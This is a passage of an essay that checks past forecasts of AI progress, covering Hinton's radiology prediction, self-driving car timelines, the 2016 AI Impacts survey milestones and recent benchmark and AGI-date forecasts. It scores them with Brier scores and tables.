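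Even on that narrower reading, Hinton's prediction had not come true after five years. After ten, Knowable Magazine credits him with foreseeing software that "matches or exceeds" physicians' performance. This is fair for some narrow tasks, but radiologists still outscored every general model on the hard cases in RadLE 2.0. Most radiology AI programs also look for one finding in one type of image, as Gans notes, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover part of a day's work. A comment under *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* proposes a stricter test, that by November 2026 the law should be the only obstacle to replacing radiologists completely. Hinton's prediction clearly fails that test, but he hadn't claimed that much.

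In a June 2026 interview, transcribed as *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton said he had been "way early". His reasons were that cheaper reading leads doctors to order more scans, and that he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who took the job because he didn't much like people. These reasons help explain why radiologists kept their jobs, but not why software still can't read most scans alone. The first is also doubtful as an account of what has happened so far, since AI help with reading can account for little of the recent growth in scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. In 2023 he predicted that it would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, or between 2033 and 2038.

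His advice was worse than his prediction. If American hospitals had taken no new trainees from 2017, they would now be missing five classes of more than 1,000 radiologists each, during a shortage. The trainee radiologist who wrote the New Republic article knows people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

### Musk, the carmakers and a sceptical forecast

Musk said in December 2015 that Tesla would have complete autonomy in about two years. In 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he expected more than a million robotaxis the following year. Customers' Teslas still need a supervising driver.

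Established companies made similar mistakes. Ford planned to have its robotaxi in service by 2021, but Argo AI, the company developing the software, closed in 2022. General Motors' Cruise planned to open a robotaxi service in San Francisco in 2019 but didn't open it until 2022. Brin came closer than Musk because his prediction was more modest, and ordinary people could ride in a driverless Waymo near Phoenix from October 2020. Lyft's forecast required driverless cars to take over most of a national business, and they still provide only about 1% of American ride-hailing trips.

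The best-known error in the other direction is in *The New Division of Labor* (2004), where the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of work that programmers could hardly reduce to rules. The evidence at the time supported them. In March 2004, the US defence research agency DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and no entrant covered more than about eight miles of the roughly 140-mile course. Five vehicles finished a similar race the next year.

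Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down all the rules for driving, but developers found they could train software on examples instead. They gave no date, so their claim can't be judged against a deadline, but Waymo's cars have since shown that driving can be automated. Their view held up better on jobs, since more than two million Americans still drive heavy trucks. Someone choosing a career in 2004 based on whether computers would soon take over driving would have done better to rely on Levy and Murnane than on Musk's later dates.

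### The 2016 survey's milestones

The forecasts in AI Impacts' surveys are a fairer test of how well people predict AI progress than famous quotations, because the researchers recorded them all before anyone knew which would fail. In 2016, respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks. Levermore (2023) checked their forecasts six and a half years later in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. The forecasts implied that about nine of the tasks would be feasible by then, and he judged that ten were.

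He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to task $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19. Their dates were about right on average, since they would have scored worse if they had expected every wait to be 1.5 times as long (0.27) or had divided every wait by 1.5 (0.26).

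The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks AI would achieve. Giving every task the same 31% chance, the share that came true, would have scored 0.21, but choosing that figure would have required hindsight. Levermore's method also slightly penalised the researchers by rounding many of their probabilities down. When he shuffled their forecasts randomly among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31.

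By mid-2026, 20 of the 32 tasks had reached their 50% dates. The table shows some of those and a few with later dates, using the survey's wording from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

| Task | 50% date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Probably met in 2019, when the program Pluribus beat professionals; it did not enter the event |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Not met |
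| Beat the best *StarCraft II* players at least half the time | 2022 | Unclear: DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | Met |
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Met |
| Provide telephone banking without annoying customers more than people do | 2024 | Unclear: depends on how one measures annoyance |
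| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | About 2025 | No public demonstration |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | Unclear: DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human baseline on 57 games in 2020 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | Met early |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2028 | Not yet due |
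| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Met in 2025, outside contest conditions |

Some results are unclear partly because the survey defined a task as "feasible" if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not any of them tried. DeepMind stopped working on *StarCraft II* after 2019, so nobody knows whether another year of work would have been enough. The translation result is clear because machines only had to match an amateur, and they have since matched or beaten professional agency translations in many languages.

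The earlier prediction for truck driving has little time left to come true. *Thousand Authors*, a set of class slides on the 2023 survey, lists truck driving as the only task whose expected date had moved noticeably later, so AI researchers did learn from the delays in automating driving.

The respondents' largest errors were in opposite directions. They expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before AI matched the best Putnam entrants. But in November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best student scored 90. Levermore noticed in 2023 that AI was ahead of the forecasts in text and coding and behind them in robotics.

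### Recent forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on written tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament. AI models scored much higher than participants expected on competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) and questions about long texts (QuALITY). Superforecasters, despite their record in other fields, underestimated AI more than the domain experts did. On those three tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the eventual results an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave them 24.6%.

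In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored the past 18 months of forecasts, including those he made as a member of the LEAP panel. The table's first five rows come from his essay, and the last three come from Epoch AI's review of a separate survey about 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
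| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon on METR's tasks | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
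| FrontierMath | Median: 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, computer use | Median: 60% by the end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking | Median: 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% |

Todd's title overstates the case a little. The respondents in Epoch AI's review predicted FrontierMath almost exactly and came fairly close on most of the other tests. But they were forecasting only about a year ahead, and some already knew that OpenAI's o3 had raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. The misses are also correlated, because if AI in general improves faster than expected, forecasts for mathematics, coding and computer use will all be too low.

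Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. On FrontierMath, for example, the rise from 2% to 40.7% over about a year was a 34-fold increase in the odds of a correct answer. Nine more months at that rate would have given about 91%, close to the 94% that followed, while adding percentage points would have given about 70%. The calculation was made with hindsight, however, and Epoch AI corrected many of the test problems between the 40.7% and 94% scores.

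Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. Todd reports that researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. The survey's forecast for high-level machine intelligence, which would include solving such problems, was 2042, so the two answers can hardly both be right. OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet validated it, and doing so could take years, but Todd also cites hundreds of less famous open problems that AI had solved by October. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027.

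### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

Todd thinks the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they expect in six months takes six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger seems to contradict him, because it marks four of its five settled predictions as missed. But the website counts near misses as misses, and two of the four missed predictions came from Hinton and Musk.

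Amodei's forecast about code fits Todd's rule fairly well when applied only to Anthropic. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, said in January 2026 that the company's share was "pretty much 100%", according to Observer. Anthropic's figure for May was "over 80%". On either account, the company got near 90% between ten months and a little over a year after the forecast. But Amodei did not limit his claim to Anthropic, and he was further off for the software industry as a whole.

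Altman's forecast is too vague to score confidently. He wrote that in 2025 the first AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change what companies produce. Programmers started delegating work to agents that year, but nobody has shown a large effect on companies' output.

The Ledger's only success, that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, comes from a disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who gave it a chance of at least 16%, and Paul Christiano, who gave it 8%. Both thought it would probably not happen, so it isn't a prediction in the usual sense.

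Most of the dates companies have given for AGI have not yet arrived. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines the only official company date its author knows of. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Redwood's author was sceptical, and the deadline is now a few months away. Todd's rule would allow up to about three times the original wait, until late 2030. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has given a range of five to ten years, or until about 2035.

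In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus says projections of imminent AGI have been "widely off the mark". That is true of Musk's projection of 2025, but it is too early to judge Anthropic's or Hassabis's.

*AI 2027* is easier to check because it describes events month by month. In February 2026 its authors estimated that progress had run at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, Observer reports. By August, according to Todd, they put it at 70–90%. If both figures are averages since publication in April 2025, and the second is taken as 80%, then progress between February and August roughly matched the scenario's pace. This calculation is rough, because the authors graded themselves and may have changed their method.

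The scenario underestimated the largest AI company's annualised revenue in September 2026. It put the figure at $38 billion, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

### Have enthusiasts been too early about jobs?

Most of the famous failed predictions in the first table were about capability or deployment, though people remember them as predictions about jobs. The table's only forecast of job displacement is Amodei's, on entry-level office work. It runs until 2030, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Amodei has since argued that AI may also expand some kinds of work. In December 2025, Hinton said AI would gain the ability to "replace many other jobs" in 2026, as Ma (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*. Nobody can score that prediction without knowing which jobs he meant and how many.

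The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2016 projection of jobs for translators and interpreters was too high. It is the only employment forecast for radiologists, translators or drivers whose target date has passed.

Predictions of little change to the economy as a whole have been more accurate. Todd says most forecasters, including him, expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and he thinks they were right. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that the forecasters of rapid technical progress were correct, but finds it hard to reconcile that progress with the lack of additional growth or job losses.

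Observer disagrees, arguing that *AI 2027* placed the disruption too late because young graduates are already suffering. It cites unemployment of 5.7% among recent American graduates at the end of 2025, against 4.4% overall. But recent graduates already had higher unemployment than the average worker before ChatGPT, so the gap alone does not show an effect of AI. The record does support the view that enthusiasts have predicted deployment too early, especially for machines that must work safely in public.

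### Famous failures and the 20-year pattern

People repeat Hinton's and Musk's predictions because they failed, so those predictions are poor evidence about forecasters in general. AI Forecast Ledger has a similar bias, since it collects "the loudest public predictions". If 100 people guess when something will happen, the earliest few guesses will attract the most attention and will usually be wrong, even if the average guess is good. Sceptics' mistakes attract less attention. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

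In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year the forecaster was writing in. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. If forecasters always put human-level AI about 20 years away, their predictions are almost no help in judging when it will arrive.

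Their collection also has a selection problem, since people who expect nothing soon have less reason to publish a date. In the early 1970s the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed dozens of computer scientists. Most of them were right not to expect human-level AI by 2014, but Armstrong and Sotala counted the whole survey as one prediction. Some individual forecasts have also stayed the same. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was already giving 2028 as his central estimate in 2011 and kept to it in 2023.

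AI Impacts' surveys don't fit the pattern so far, because the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence has shrunk by much more than the time that has passed. But the latest wait, 18 years, is within the range Armstrong and Sotala found. If researchers surveyed in 2030 still expect to wait 18 years, the old pattern will have returned. A wait of 12 years or less would mean the predicted date was no longer getting later.
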